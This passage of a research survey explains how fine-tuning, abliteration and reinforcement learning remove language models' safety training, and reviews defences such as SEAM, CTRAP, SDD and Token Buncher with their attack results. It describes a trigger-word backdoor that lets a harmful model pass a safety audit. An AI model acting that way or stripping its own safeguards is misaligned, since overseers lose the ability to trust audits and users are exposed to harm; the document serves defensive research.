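# Conditional capability removal and tamper-resistant safeguards in fine-tuned models

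## Fine-tuning, safeguards and the conditions that trigger them

A conditional safeguard is a protection in an AI model, or in the service around it, that acts only when a stated condition holds. One design ruins a model's general abilities if someone trains it on harmful material, and another withholds an ability from anyone who lacks a key. Developers look for such protections because the ordinary kind, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, is easy for an outsider to remove if they can train the model further. But businesses and researchers also use this further training, called fine-tuning, to adapt models to legitimate work, so a protection that stopped all of it would make a model much less useful.

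### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two processing nodes in the model, and together the weights determine what text the model produces for a given input. Developers first set the weights by pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

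Training works by reducing a number called the loss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the desired answer. An answer with probability 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. In gradient descent, the training program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these changes. The group of examples used for each step is a batch, and one pass through the dataset is an epoch.

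Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task of fine-tuning as

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the initial weights and Δθ is the change that training makes to them. Each of the m examples has a standing instruction s, a user's message u and a target answer a. The expression has the same form whether the target answer is a recipe or a phishing email, and gradient descent lowers the loss on either. Because the probability of an answer depends on the input before it, training can tie a behaviour to particular words in a prompt.

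Changing every weight of a large model is expensive. The usual economy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights; at rank 16, B and A together have about 131,000. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. These savings are as useful to an attacker as to a customer. Anyone who has the adapter can add BA to the original matrix, or subtract it again to recover W₀.

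### The 2023 finding

Safety training of chat models uses thousands or millions of examples. Qi and colleagues examined how much fine-tuning would undo this training. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. They measured the harmfulness rate, which is the share of 330 prohibited requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the worst score on a five-point scale.

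| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that reward obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

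The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own standing instruction. The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. OpenAI's screening of training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples, and no filter the team tried flagged the obedience examples. Adding refusals to the training data lowered the rate but did not return it to its original level. With 100 safe examples added to the 100 harmful ones, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 23.0%.

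Both models are long out of date, but the results in the lower half of the table still influence research. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary public datasets, and a customer who trains on them has no bad intent. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for attacks on model weights, accordingly separates accidental tampering, in which a developer weakens safeguards while pursuing a benign goal, from malicious tampering.

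### Refusing a request and lacking the ability

The ten-example attack on Llama-2 took five gradient steps. That is too few to plausibly teach a model how to commit fraud or write malware from nothing, so the ability must already have been in the weights, and safety training had only taught the model to refuse. Qi and colleagues concluded much the same, that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

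Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, also distinguish models that refuse to use a capability from models that lack it. Refusal training leaves the capability in the parameters, and an attacker can remove the refusal with a short fine-tuning run or with abliteration, an edit to the weights that suppresses the internal direction producing refusals. Such an attack would recover little from a model that lacks the capability. Developers try to produce such a model by leaving dangerous material out of the training data (data filtering) or by removing the knowledge afterwards (unlearning). The two kinds of model can look identical from outside, since neither gives the user an answer.

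When benign fine-tuning weakens refusals, the model might have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but refuse less. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused when asked how to rob a bank. After 200 LoRA steps on Alpaca, it began to lay out a plan, but after 200 steps on school mathematics problems instead, it still refused. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

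The team trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 versions about as well as in the originals. The change appeared slightly later, at the last piece of text before the answer. There, in the versions with weakened refusals, the probe's original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 3% at the last word of the request. A probe can show that the activations carry information, but not that the model uses it. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the models simply forgot how to recognise harmful requests, and it suggests that a repair should target the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

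### Open weights and fine-tuning services

How far a developer can defend a model's safeguards depends on who runs the training. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Bengio and colleagues point out that releasing one is irreversible, because hosting sites can take the model down but nobody can recall the copies already made, and the developer cannot force a later fix on those who hold them. As Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Few Steps Further*, whoever holds a copy controls the data, the training objective, the learning rate and the number of updates. The developer has only one chance to build a defence, before release, and an attacker can then work against the finished version.

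In a fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and returns access to it. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could change was the number of epochs. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three places where such a provider can look for misuse: the uploaded dataset, the fine-tuned model and the model's later use. The provider also has to keep the model able to learn customers' benign tasks, an obligation that a publisher of open weights can more easily ignore. *Safety Anchor* (2026) proposes a defence for this setting that is meant to prevent the removal of guardrails while preserving that ability.

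OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, the best-known of this kind. It told developers on 7 May 2026 that existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum.

### Four kinds of condition

The condition that triggers a safeguard can be in the input, the weights, the training data or the identity of the person asking.

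A condition on the input is called a key or trigger. For example, a model might write code that exploits security holes only when the prompt contains a secret string, and otherwise act as if it couldn't. Qi and colleagues showed how an attacker could use this. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo so that its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain requests and 63.3% on the same requests with three trigger words added. A harmful model trained this way could pass a safety audit. A defender can use the same mechanism to lock an ability behind a password.

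Some safeguards are triggered by changes to the model's weights. Proud and Fram worked with small "tamper-reporting" models, trained to print a standard disclosure note when an edit to the weights suppresses refusal. Other models respond more drastically, losing their general abilities under harmful fine-tuning.

A safeguard triggered by the training data requires someone to inspect that data. In Microsoft's Azure fine-tuning service, a job fails if the uploaded examples contain harmful content above a set severity, and the customer receives a message naming the categories of harmful content.

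The last kind concerns who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that gives computer security defenders fuller access to its models' skills. In April 2026 the company followed with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive variant for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access.

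Only conditions on the input or the weights can still trigger a safeguard after a model is downloaded. Checks on data and identity require a provider that controls access to the weights, so they no longer apply once someone else has a copy.

### False triggers

Any conditional safeguard can also trigger falsely, acting on legitimate use or benign fine-tuning, and customers of fine-tuning services complain about this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the service rejected as unsafe a dataset the developer considered fully compliant with policy. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a model that was trained on an old dataset with identical settings but failed checks its predecessor had passed. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. These are customers' accounts of their own data, so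 they show that disputes occur but not how often.

They also make it unclear what counts as a false trigger. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Suppose a customer's clean dataset produces a model that helps with bank robberies, as Alpaca did in the experiment above. Blocking that model is a false trigger if judged by the data, but correct if judged by the model's behavior. Cao and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset three times with different random seeds, and in 4 of 40 combinations some runs crossed their ten-point threshold while others did not. A test of the finished model could therefore give the same customer different results on the same data.

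### What a conditional safeguard must do

Four demands follow. The safeguard has to act when its condition holds and stay inactive otherwise; it has to survive attempts to remove it; and it has to leave nearby skills intact, so that a model stripped of one dangerous skill in biology can still help a medical student. Proud and Fram state the requirement for removing a capability as two inequalities, which serve for conditional safeguards more generally:

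$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \le \varepsilon$$

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\ f \in \mathcal{F}} M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau$$

In the first, θ₀ is the original model, θ is the protected one, and ΔU is the loss in skills the developer wants to keep. That loss must stay below a bound ε. In one set of tests with programming skills, for example, the drop in the share of working programs in each neighbouring language had to stay below 0.10.

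The second inequality requires the model's remaining harmful ability to stay below a threshold τ under every allowed attack and question format. The set 𝒜(B) contains every attack that fits within a budget B of training steps, data and computing power, and a(θ) is the model after one such attack. M measures the harmful ability that remains when a tester asks in format f. The format matters because a model may fail an open question and still pick the right answer from a list. The term "cast" rounds the weights to the numerical precision in which people will run the model.

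The word "all" makes the second inequality hard to establish, because testers can try only a sample of attacks. One successful attack refutes the inequality, but it remains unproven however many attacks fail. The attacker's budget, B, matters just as much. Proud and Fram concede that an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so no safeguard in the weights holds against an unlimited B. A claim of tamper resistance therefore means little without a stated budget, and when the weights are open, the attacker chooses the budget after seeing the defence.

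The first inequality compares two models before any customer has fine-tuned them, so a model that loses its skills under benign fine-tuning could still satisfy it. To account for false triggers, the skills on the left-hand side must include those the model has after legitimate training and, where a key exists, those available to a user who holds it.

Harmful ability, the quantity M, must also be defined carefully, because a model that agrees to everything but produces gibberish is no use to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. They measure these separately. Harmful loss is the average prediction loss on answers that fulfil harmful requests, and capability loss is the same average on ordinary tasks. An attacker needs both to be low. Self-destruction lets harmful fine-tuning proceed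 but makes capability loss rise as harmful loss falls, so the attacker ends up with a broken model. Anchoring keeps harmful loss high, so the same training makes little progress towards harmful behaviour.

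## Experiments with models that lose their abilities under harmful fine-tuning

The first experiment of this kind used a very small model. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed "task blocking", which means training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task works no better than starting from random weights, while the model stays useful for its intended tasks. They wanted a last layer of defence because they assumed that weights would eventually leak or become public.

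They defined the attacker's gain from n examples of the harmful task as

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} M\big(a(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} M\big(a(\theta^{r},D_n)\big)$$

Here θ is the released model, θʳ is the same network with random weights, Dₙ is the attacker's dataset, a is one way of fine-tuning on it, and M is accuracy on the harmful task. The gain is positive for an ordinary pre-trained model, which is why people download such models, and a successful block reduces it to zero or below.

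Their training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop simulates an attack. It copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for up to K steps, with a learning rate and an output layer that the program also tunes in the attacker's favour. The outer loop then updates the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\ell^{d}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{h}_k\Big)$$

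The term ℓᵈ is the loss on the desired task, and ℓʰₖ is the loss on the harmful task after k simulated fine-tuning steps. Because ℓʰₖ has a minus sign, gradient descent lowers the first loss and raises the second. Adversarial censoring, an older method, removes harmful information from the current model but ignores what later fine-tuning could recover. MLAC also recalibrates the model's outputs before measuring the harmful loss. Otherwise, training could produce a model that gets every yes-or-no question wrong, and an attacker could get the right answers by flipping them.

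The test used BERT-tiny, a small language model for classifying text, and a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. The team replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a random network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The simulated adversary searched 50 combinations of settings, and the team repeated this search six times with different data. At every dataset size, the blocked model was about as bad at identifying gender as a random network, whereas adversarial censoring made no visible difference.

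Most encouragingly, simulating 16 steps of an attack during training was enough to hold off an adversary who took up to 1,000. Simulating a whole attack at each training step would take too much compute, so the approach depends on short simulations protecting against long attacks. But this was one task on one tiny model, and the defender had to specify the harmful task beforehand and collect data for it. The blocked model also learned to classify professions from few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did, though Henderson and colleagues point out that MLAC had already trained it on professions. They left open whether such a model could still learn other benign tasks. Despite the name, this is an example of anchoring, because harmful fine-tuning failed to improve the model but didn't remove any ability it already had.

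### SEAM: two gradients in opposition

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that earlier defences only slowed harmful fine-tuning, because the gradient on harmful data still pointed towards a lower harmful loss and an attacker could reach it with a higher learning rate or more data. Their method, SEAM, shapes the weights so that updates that lower the harmful loss raise the loss on everything else. As a result, harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's other abilities.

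Let gₐ be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on benign ones. SEAM adds their cosine similarity to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sd}(\theta)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, so minimising it turns them towards opposite directions.

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8, and an attacker moves the weights by 0.1 against the harmful gradient. For a small move, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the displacement:

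$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{harmful}\approx-0.1\,(g_a\cdot g_a)=-0.10$$

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{benign}\approx-0.1\,(g_b\cdot g_a)=-0.1\times(-0.8)=+0.08$$

Each 0.10 of progress the attacker makes raises the benign loss by 0.08. This estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, but real losses curve. The next term in the approximation is half the square of the step times the curvature in that direction. With a step of 0.1, a curvature of −16 in the benign loss would contribute −0.08 and cancel the damage entirely. Shrinking the step tenfold shrinks the damage tenfold but the correction a hundredfold, so the estimate is reliable only for small steps. The loss term also sets the angle between the gradients only at the released weights. That angle may change with each step the attacker takes, so experiments are needed to show whether the gradients stay opposed over hundreds of steps.

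SEAM has two more terms. The unlearning term raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker starts further away and needs more steps, each of which does damage. By itself this could wreck the model before release, so the team dampened it with a logarithm. The refusal term trains the model to answer the same harmful prompts with refusals, which GPT-4o wrote. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{unlearn}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{refuse}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{sd}$$

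with α = 1 and β = 0.01. Wang and colleagues removed each term in turn. Without the refusal term the model scored near chance on general tests before anyone attacked it. Without the unlearning term the damage from an attack was milder, and without the gradient term the model's general abilities survived the attacks, so that term is what causes the collapse.

Minimising the cosine is expensive if done directly. The program needs to know how each gradient changes as the weights change, which is a matter of second derivatives. The full table of these, the Hessian, has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion. But the calculation needs only the Hessian multiplied by one particular vector, and there is a cheap way to estimate that product: move the weights a tiny distance h along the vector, compute the gradient again, and see how much it changed.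 Applied to both gradients, this gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{sd}\approx\frac{1}{h}\left(\frac{g_b(\theta+h\,\delta_b)-g_b(\theta)}{\lVert g_b\rVert}+\frac{g_a(\theta+h\,\delta_a)-g_a(\theta)}{\lVert g_a\rVert}\right)$$

The vector δ_b is the harmful gradient, scaled to length 1, minus the part of it that lies along the benign gradient; δₐ is the same with the two gradients swapped. This term requires four ordinary gradient calculations per training step and no second derivatives. Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to h, apart from smaller terms. When h is too small, however, rounding errors in the subtraction dominate. They chose h = 0.001. At one millionth, or at 0.01 and above, SEAM either harmed the model before any attack or was less effective. Training took about three times as long as without the gradient term.

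### How SEAM held up under attack

The team protected the chat version of Llama-2-7B with 500 steps of training on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset covering 14 categories of harm, and 4,000 benign examples from Alpaca. In the standard attack, they fine-tuned the protected model for 250 steps on 1,000 other BeaverTails examples, at five learning rates. A classifier rated how harmful the answers were. The general score is the average of four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, where guessing would score roughly 25. The attacked rows below are averages of 20 runs.

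| Attack learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general score | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

SEAM can produce a near-zero harmfulness score either by preserving the model's refusals under weak attacks or by destroying its ability to write coherently under strong ones. In the sample answers, the protected model still refuses in fluent English at a learning rate of 0.00005, but at 0.0001 it prints strings of "to", "the" and "a".

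Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general score stays above 30. None of the attacks in their main comparison compromised Llama-2-7B, though they varied the amount of harmful data, the optimiser and the use of LoRA. Much slower and longer training also failed, but one run came close, with a harmfulness of 9.9 and a general score of 39.2. The team also could not restore a destroyed model's abilities. Fifty passes over 10,000 examples raised its general score from 24.5 to 25.8 at best.

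Outside the default setting, two attacks succeeded by the same threshold. One left Llama-3.2-3B with a harmfulness of 17.5 and a general score of 40.4, and the other left Llama-3.1-8B with 12.6 and 35.5. The undefended versions reached a harmfulness of about 78 under those attacks, so SEAM still removed most of the harm.

To test whether SEAM works against kinds of harm absent from its training, the team trained it on seven BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. Under the strongest attack, the general score fell from 50.9 to 26.6 and harmfulness was zero. Under the weakest attack, general abilities stayed intact and harmfulness reached 11.7, compared with 27.1 for the undefended model, which again crosses the threshold. This is good evidence that SEAM's protection extends beyond the categories it was trained on. But both sets of categories came from one dataset with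 one style of question and answer, and SEAM may be responding partly to that style.

Abliteration succeeded on 98% of requests against SEAM, compared with 99% against the undefended model. SEAM's opposed gradients offer no protection because abliteration does not follow the harmful gradient. Adding 500 more varied refusals to the training reduced the success rate to 36%.

### Whether benign training sets SEAM off

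To check for false triggers, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned protected and undefended models on the same benign tasks and compared the results:

| Benign task | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| News topics | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| School mathematics | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| Following general instructions | 40.4 | 43.7 |
| Mathematics and logic questions | 44.7 | 43.3 |
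| Medical questions | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Law and politics questions | 52.8 | 53.5 |

The differences are small and go both ways, with no sign of a collapse. Sorting film reviews is an easy test, however, because the reviews look nothing like harmful data. For a harder test, the team fine-tuned both models on 2,000 sensitive but benign prompts with helpful answers, then evaluated them on unsafe questions and on XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. SEAM's mistaken refusals fell from 16% to 8%, and the undefended model's fell from 24% to 14%. On the unsafe questions, SEAM's refusal rate fell from 100% to 98%, and the undefended model's fell to 90%. SEAM's general score rose from 50.8 to 52.4.

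This result is reassuring, but the team used LoRA to get it, which is a weakness. Their LoRA attacks with truly harmful data also barely triggered the loss of abilities, leaving general scores between about 44 and 49. Retraining all the weights on sensitive material, as a hospital or security firm might, would be a harder test of the safeguard.

The team also mixed harmful examples into benign training data, using a learning rate of 0.00005. With 20% harmful data, the undefended model's harmfulness rose to 76.6 and SEAM's rose to 9.5. SEAM's general score was 50.8, almost the same as before training. The score barely changed across all the mixtures, staying between 50.7 and 52.6, although Wang and colleagues describe the outcome as "graceful utility degradation". The model kept refusing, and the self-destruct mechanism did not activate.

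The earlier example suggests why. In a batch with one-fifth harmful data, the average gradient is 0.2 times the harmful gradient plus 0.8 times the benign one. With unit gradients and a cosine of −0.8, a descent step of size 0.1 lowers benign loss by 0.064 and raises harmful loss by 0.044. The benign examples outweigh the harmful ones, and in this idealised case benign loss starts to rise only when the harmful share passes about 56%. The real model did not match the example exactly, since its harmfulness rose gradually as the harmful share grew. But with purely harmful data at the same learning rate, its general score fell to 42.7. The damage therefore begins somewhere between 20% and 100% harmful data, a range in which the team tested no mixtures.

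A high trigger point is good for customers, because a few objectionable examples in a large dataset will not ruin their model. It is less useful to a provider who wants self-destruction to deter people from hiding harmful examples among harmless ones. In that case, protection depends on the model continuing to refuse harmful requests, and at 20% its refusals only narrowly met the team's own threshold. The trigger also depends on the learning rate, as the table of attacks shows, so SEAM's condition is better understood as a limit on how strongly harmful training changes the weights than as a test of whether the training data is harmful.

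### CTRAP: collapse into a single word

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise unlearning as a defence against harmful fine-tuning. They took two Llama-2-7B models that had undergone unlearning and fine-tuned them on 500 harmful examples. The models resisted at first, but after about 400 steps their losses were close to those of an undefended model. Yi and colleagues attribute this to general adaptability. A model that has lost some harmful knowledge can still read, reason and learn, so it quickly relearns the harmful task. On this view, a defence should remove that adaptability, but only when an attacker fine-tunes the model.

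CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", looks one step ahead during safety training:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell(\theta;D_{align})+\lambda\,\ell_{collapse}\big(\theta-s\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;D_{harm});\,D_{general}\big)$$

The first term is ordinary safety training. For the second, the program computes the harmful gradient, takes a hypothetical step of size s along it, and checks how the resulting model would behave in general conversation. The collapse loss is low if that model would emit one fixed word, such as "error", whatever the context. Training therefore finds weights that work normally but produce repetition once harmful training changes them. MLAC also simulates an attack, but its aim is to keep harmful loss high afterwards, while CTRAP's is to make the attacked model useless.

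Yi and colleagues focused on fine-tuning services. They measured the share of 1,000 harmful prompts for which a moderation model flagged the fine-tuned model's answer. On Gemma2-9B, 500 harmful examples raised this share to 65.5% without a defence and 11.3% with CTRAP. When a quarter of an otherwise benign dataset was harmful, the shares were 28.4% and 3.3%. CTRAP's protection weakened with more harmful data, as the share rose from 2.5% after 300 examples to 7.2% after 400 and 11.3% after 500, the largest number reported.

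To test benign use, the team fine-tuned three protected models on 500 examples each of film-review sentiment, news topics and school mathematics. The models' average accuracy was 93.7% on sentiment, 84.9% on news and 40.7% on mathematics, compared with 93.0%, 85.6% and 40.7% for models without a trap. The largest loss was three points, for Qwen2-7B on mathematics. None of these tasks is close to anything harmful, so the team did not test the sensitive data on which false triggers are most likely.

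The evidence that CTRAP's models collapse is weaker than the evidence that they stop giving harmful answers, because the main comparisons include no tests of general ability after an attack. The paper plots the collapse loss during harmful fine-tuning and interprets its rise as the trap activating, but by the paper's own definition, that loss should fall as the model becomes more inclined to emit the fixed word. The clearest sign of collapse is a sample answer that begins "There are no" and then repeats "error" over and over. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In one test with 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers was 2.2% at the chosen values of λ and s, and 12.2% when either was poorly set.

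### SDD: good answers to the wrong questions

The simplest design, *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), produces the protected model through ordinary fine-tuning, without simulated attacks or special gradients. The training data pairs each of 8,000 harmful instructions with a well-written answer to a different question. A request for help with bullying a child online, for example, gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A text-comparison model checked each pair and replaced any answer that was too similar to the request.

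Chen and colleagues reason that harmful fine-tuning raises the probability of the harmful answer and lowers the probability of whatever the model would have said before. If the old answer was a refusal, the model loses only the refusal, but if it was fluent, informative prose, fine-tuning weakens the abilities the model needs to write anything useful. They support this with a theorem about a much simplified model, a feature selector followed by a linear classifier. The theorem shows that harmful fine-tuning lowers general accuracy under some conditions, but not that a real language model meets them, so the argument depends on the experiments.

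With SDD, Llama-2-7b-Chat had a harmfulness rate of 0% after fine-tuning on 10 or 100 harmful examples, compared with 50% and 80% without it. That rate counts only the worst answers, and some milder harm remained, with average scores between 1.6 and 2.6 on a five-point scale where 1 is harmless. On the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, the harmfulness rate with SDD was between 15% and 21% after harmful fine-tuning.

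Harmful fine-tuning reduced the protected chat model's general ability, as intended. Its score fell from 47.0 to 29.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 33.0 to 13.8 on a test of elementary science. Chen and colleagues did not report these scores for an undefended model after the same attack, so their results don't show how much of the drop SDD caused. SDD probably caused most of it, because Wang and colleagues' undefended models lost very little ability under harmful fine-tuning.

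After benign fine-tuning on chatbot conversations, the two scores rose to 49.1 and 35.0. But SDD has its own false-trigger problem, which these tests would miss. A protected model answers dangerous questions with irrelevant text, so a nurse who asks about overdoses could get a paragraph about something else, with no indication that a safeguard caused it. The team's second version opens such answers with an explicit refusal and resisted attacks about as well, but the irrelevant text still follows.

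### Token Buncher: closing off reinforcement learning

In all these attacks, the attacker supplies harmful answers and the model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning needs questions but no example answers. The model produces several answers to each question, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the two forms of attack on equal hardware. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 78.6% of 313 dangerous requests, compared with 68.1% after the most harmful of three imitation runs. Its mathematics score stayed at 89.2% after reinforcement learning but fell to 49.4% after that imitation run, so an attacker who wants a capable model would prefer reinforcement learning.

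The defence rests on the fact that reinforcement learning needs variety. In a common method, the program compares each answer's score with the average for its group and adjusts the weights according to the difference. If all four answers in a group are the same refusal, the differences are zero and there is nothing to learn. A model that gives one fixed refusal with a probability of 99% will produce a group with any variation at all only about 4% of the time. The technical measure of variety is entropy,

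$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token, or piece of text. Feng and colleagues prove that the learning signal is at most proportional to the square root of the average entropy. Drive entropy towards zero, and the signal vanishes whatever the attacker rewards.

Token Buncher therefore uses reinforcement learning itself to anchor the model, rewarding it for low entropy on harmful questions and for staying close to its original behaviour on benign ones. It also adds a self-destruction mechanism, which takes 1% of the probability and spreads it at random over tokens the model would hardly ever choose. A normal user does not notice this noise, but an attacker who forces the model away from its refusal makes those tokens more likely, which amplifies the noise until the output becomes gibberish.

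Across three models and four reinforcement-learning methods, at most 2% of a protected model's answers were harmful after an attack, compared with 43% to 86% for unprotected models. The team also built a test of expert knowledge put to malicious use. Attacks raised an unprotected Qwen2.5-7B's score on this test from about 15% to about 65%, while the protected model ended between 4% and 8%, below its starting score.

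The same protected model scored 87.6% in school mathematics, down from 89.4%, and answered 96.0% of safe but suspicious-looking questions, down from 98.4%. Creative writing scores barely changed, even though the method suppresses variety. In benign fine-tuning on number puzzles and on mathematics, a protected 3-billion-parameter model learned about as fast as the original. The defence was weaker against unfamiliar material. When the attack used requests framed as role-play and invented scenarios, about 14% of answers were harmful. Adding a tenth of that material to the defender's own training data brought this below 1%, but the defender can only do this before releasing the weights.

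### What developers can learn from testing their own defences

Each of these teams designed a defence, chose the attacks on it and tuned both. Such tests work well for showing that a mechanism exists. When Wang and colleagues removed the gradient term, the collapse disappeared, and that result does not depend on how clever their attacks were. Developers can also show that a named attack fails within a stated budget and that particular benign tasks still work. It is much harder for them to show that no other attack would succeed, because they know which training method they prepared for and tend to take the defence and attack data from the same source. SEAM, CTRAP and Token Buncher all used BeaverTails for both the defence and the main attack.

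Because Feng and colleagues needed something to compare Token Buncher with, they also tested SEAM and CTRAP. Under reinforcement learning neither gave much protection. On Qwen2.5-7B with SEAM, 62% to 72% of answers to the dangerous requests were harmful, depending on the method, against 70% to 80% with no defence. That is outside what SEAM's developers claimed for it. The results for benign use, measured before any attack, are harder to explain:

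| Qwen2.5-7B | School mathematics | Difficult examination questions | Safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.4% | 57.2% | 98.4% |
| CTRAP | 60.2% | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| SEAM | 36.4% | 47.1% | 59.6% |
| Token Buncher | 87.6% | 56.1% | 96.0% |

Wang and colleagues had reported that SEAM lowered the same model's score on their general tests by less than three points, from 65.9 to 63.3, and that it reduced mistaken refusals on Llama-2-7B. Both accounts could be accurate. Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each model, while Feng and colleagues ran every rival method with its default settings. Multiple-choice tests may also miss damage that appears when a model has to write out a calculation. But a safeguard that needs expert tuning to avoid halving a model's mathematics score is less practical than one that works with its default settings, and Feng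 and colleagues had an incentive to accept weak results from rival methods. Other researchers have since tested CTRAP and SDD with longer training than their developers used. To settle the disagreement over how much SEAM reduces performance for honest users, researchers with no defence of their own in the comparison would need to run both sets of benign tests on the same protected weights.

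## Experiments with models that resist learning harmful behaviour

Anchoring aims to keep a model from making progress during harmful training, as Henderson and colleagues' MLAC did for one task on BERT-tiny. In 2024 four teams tried the idea on larger models with SOPHON, RepNoise, TAR and Booster. These methods are old for this field, but researchers still compare new defences with them. Gradient Immunity, from August 2026, instead cuts off the training signal from harmful examples.

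### Training against simulated attacks

The goal of *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is "non-fine-tunable learning", in which a released model keeps doing its original task, but fine-tuning it for a restricted task takes at least as many resources as training a new model from scratch. An earlier approach, non-transferable learning, lowered accuracy on the restricted task only until someone fine-tuned the model.

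SOPHON alternates between two phases. In the first, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on restricted data for 50 steps, with randomly drawn learning rates and batch sizes. It adds up the copy's errors over those steps and changes the original weights so that such copies do worse. In the second, it trains the original weights on the original task as usual.

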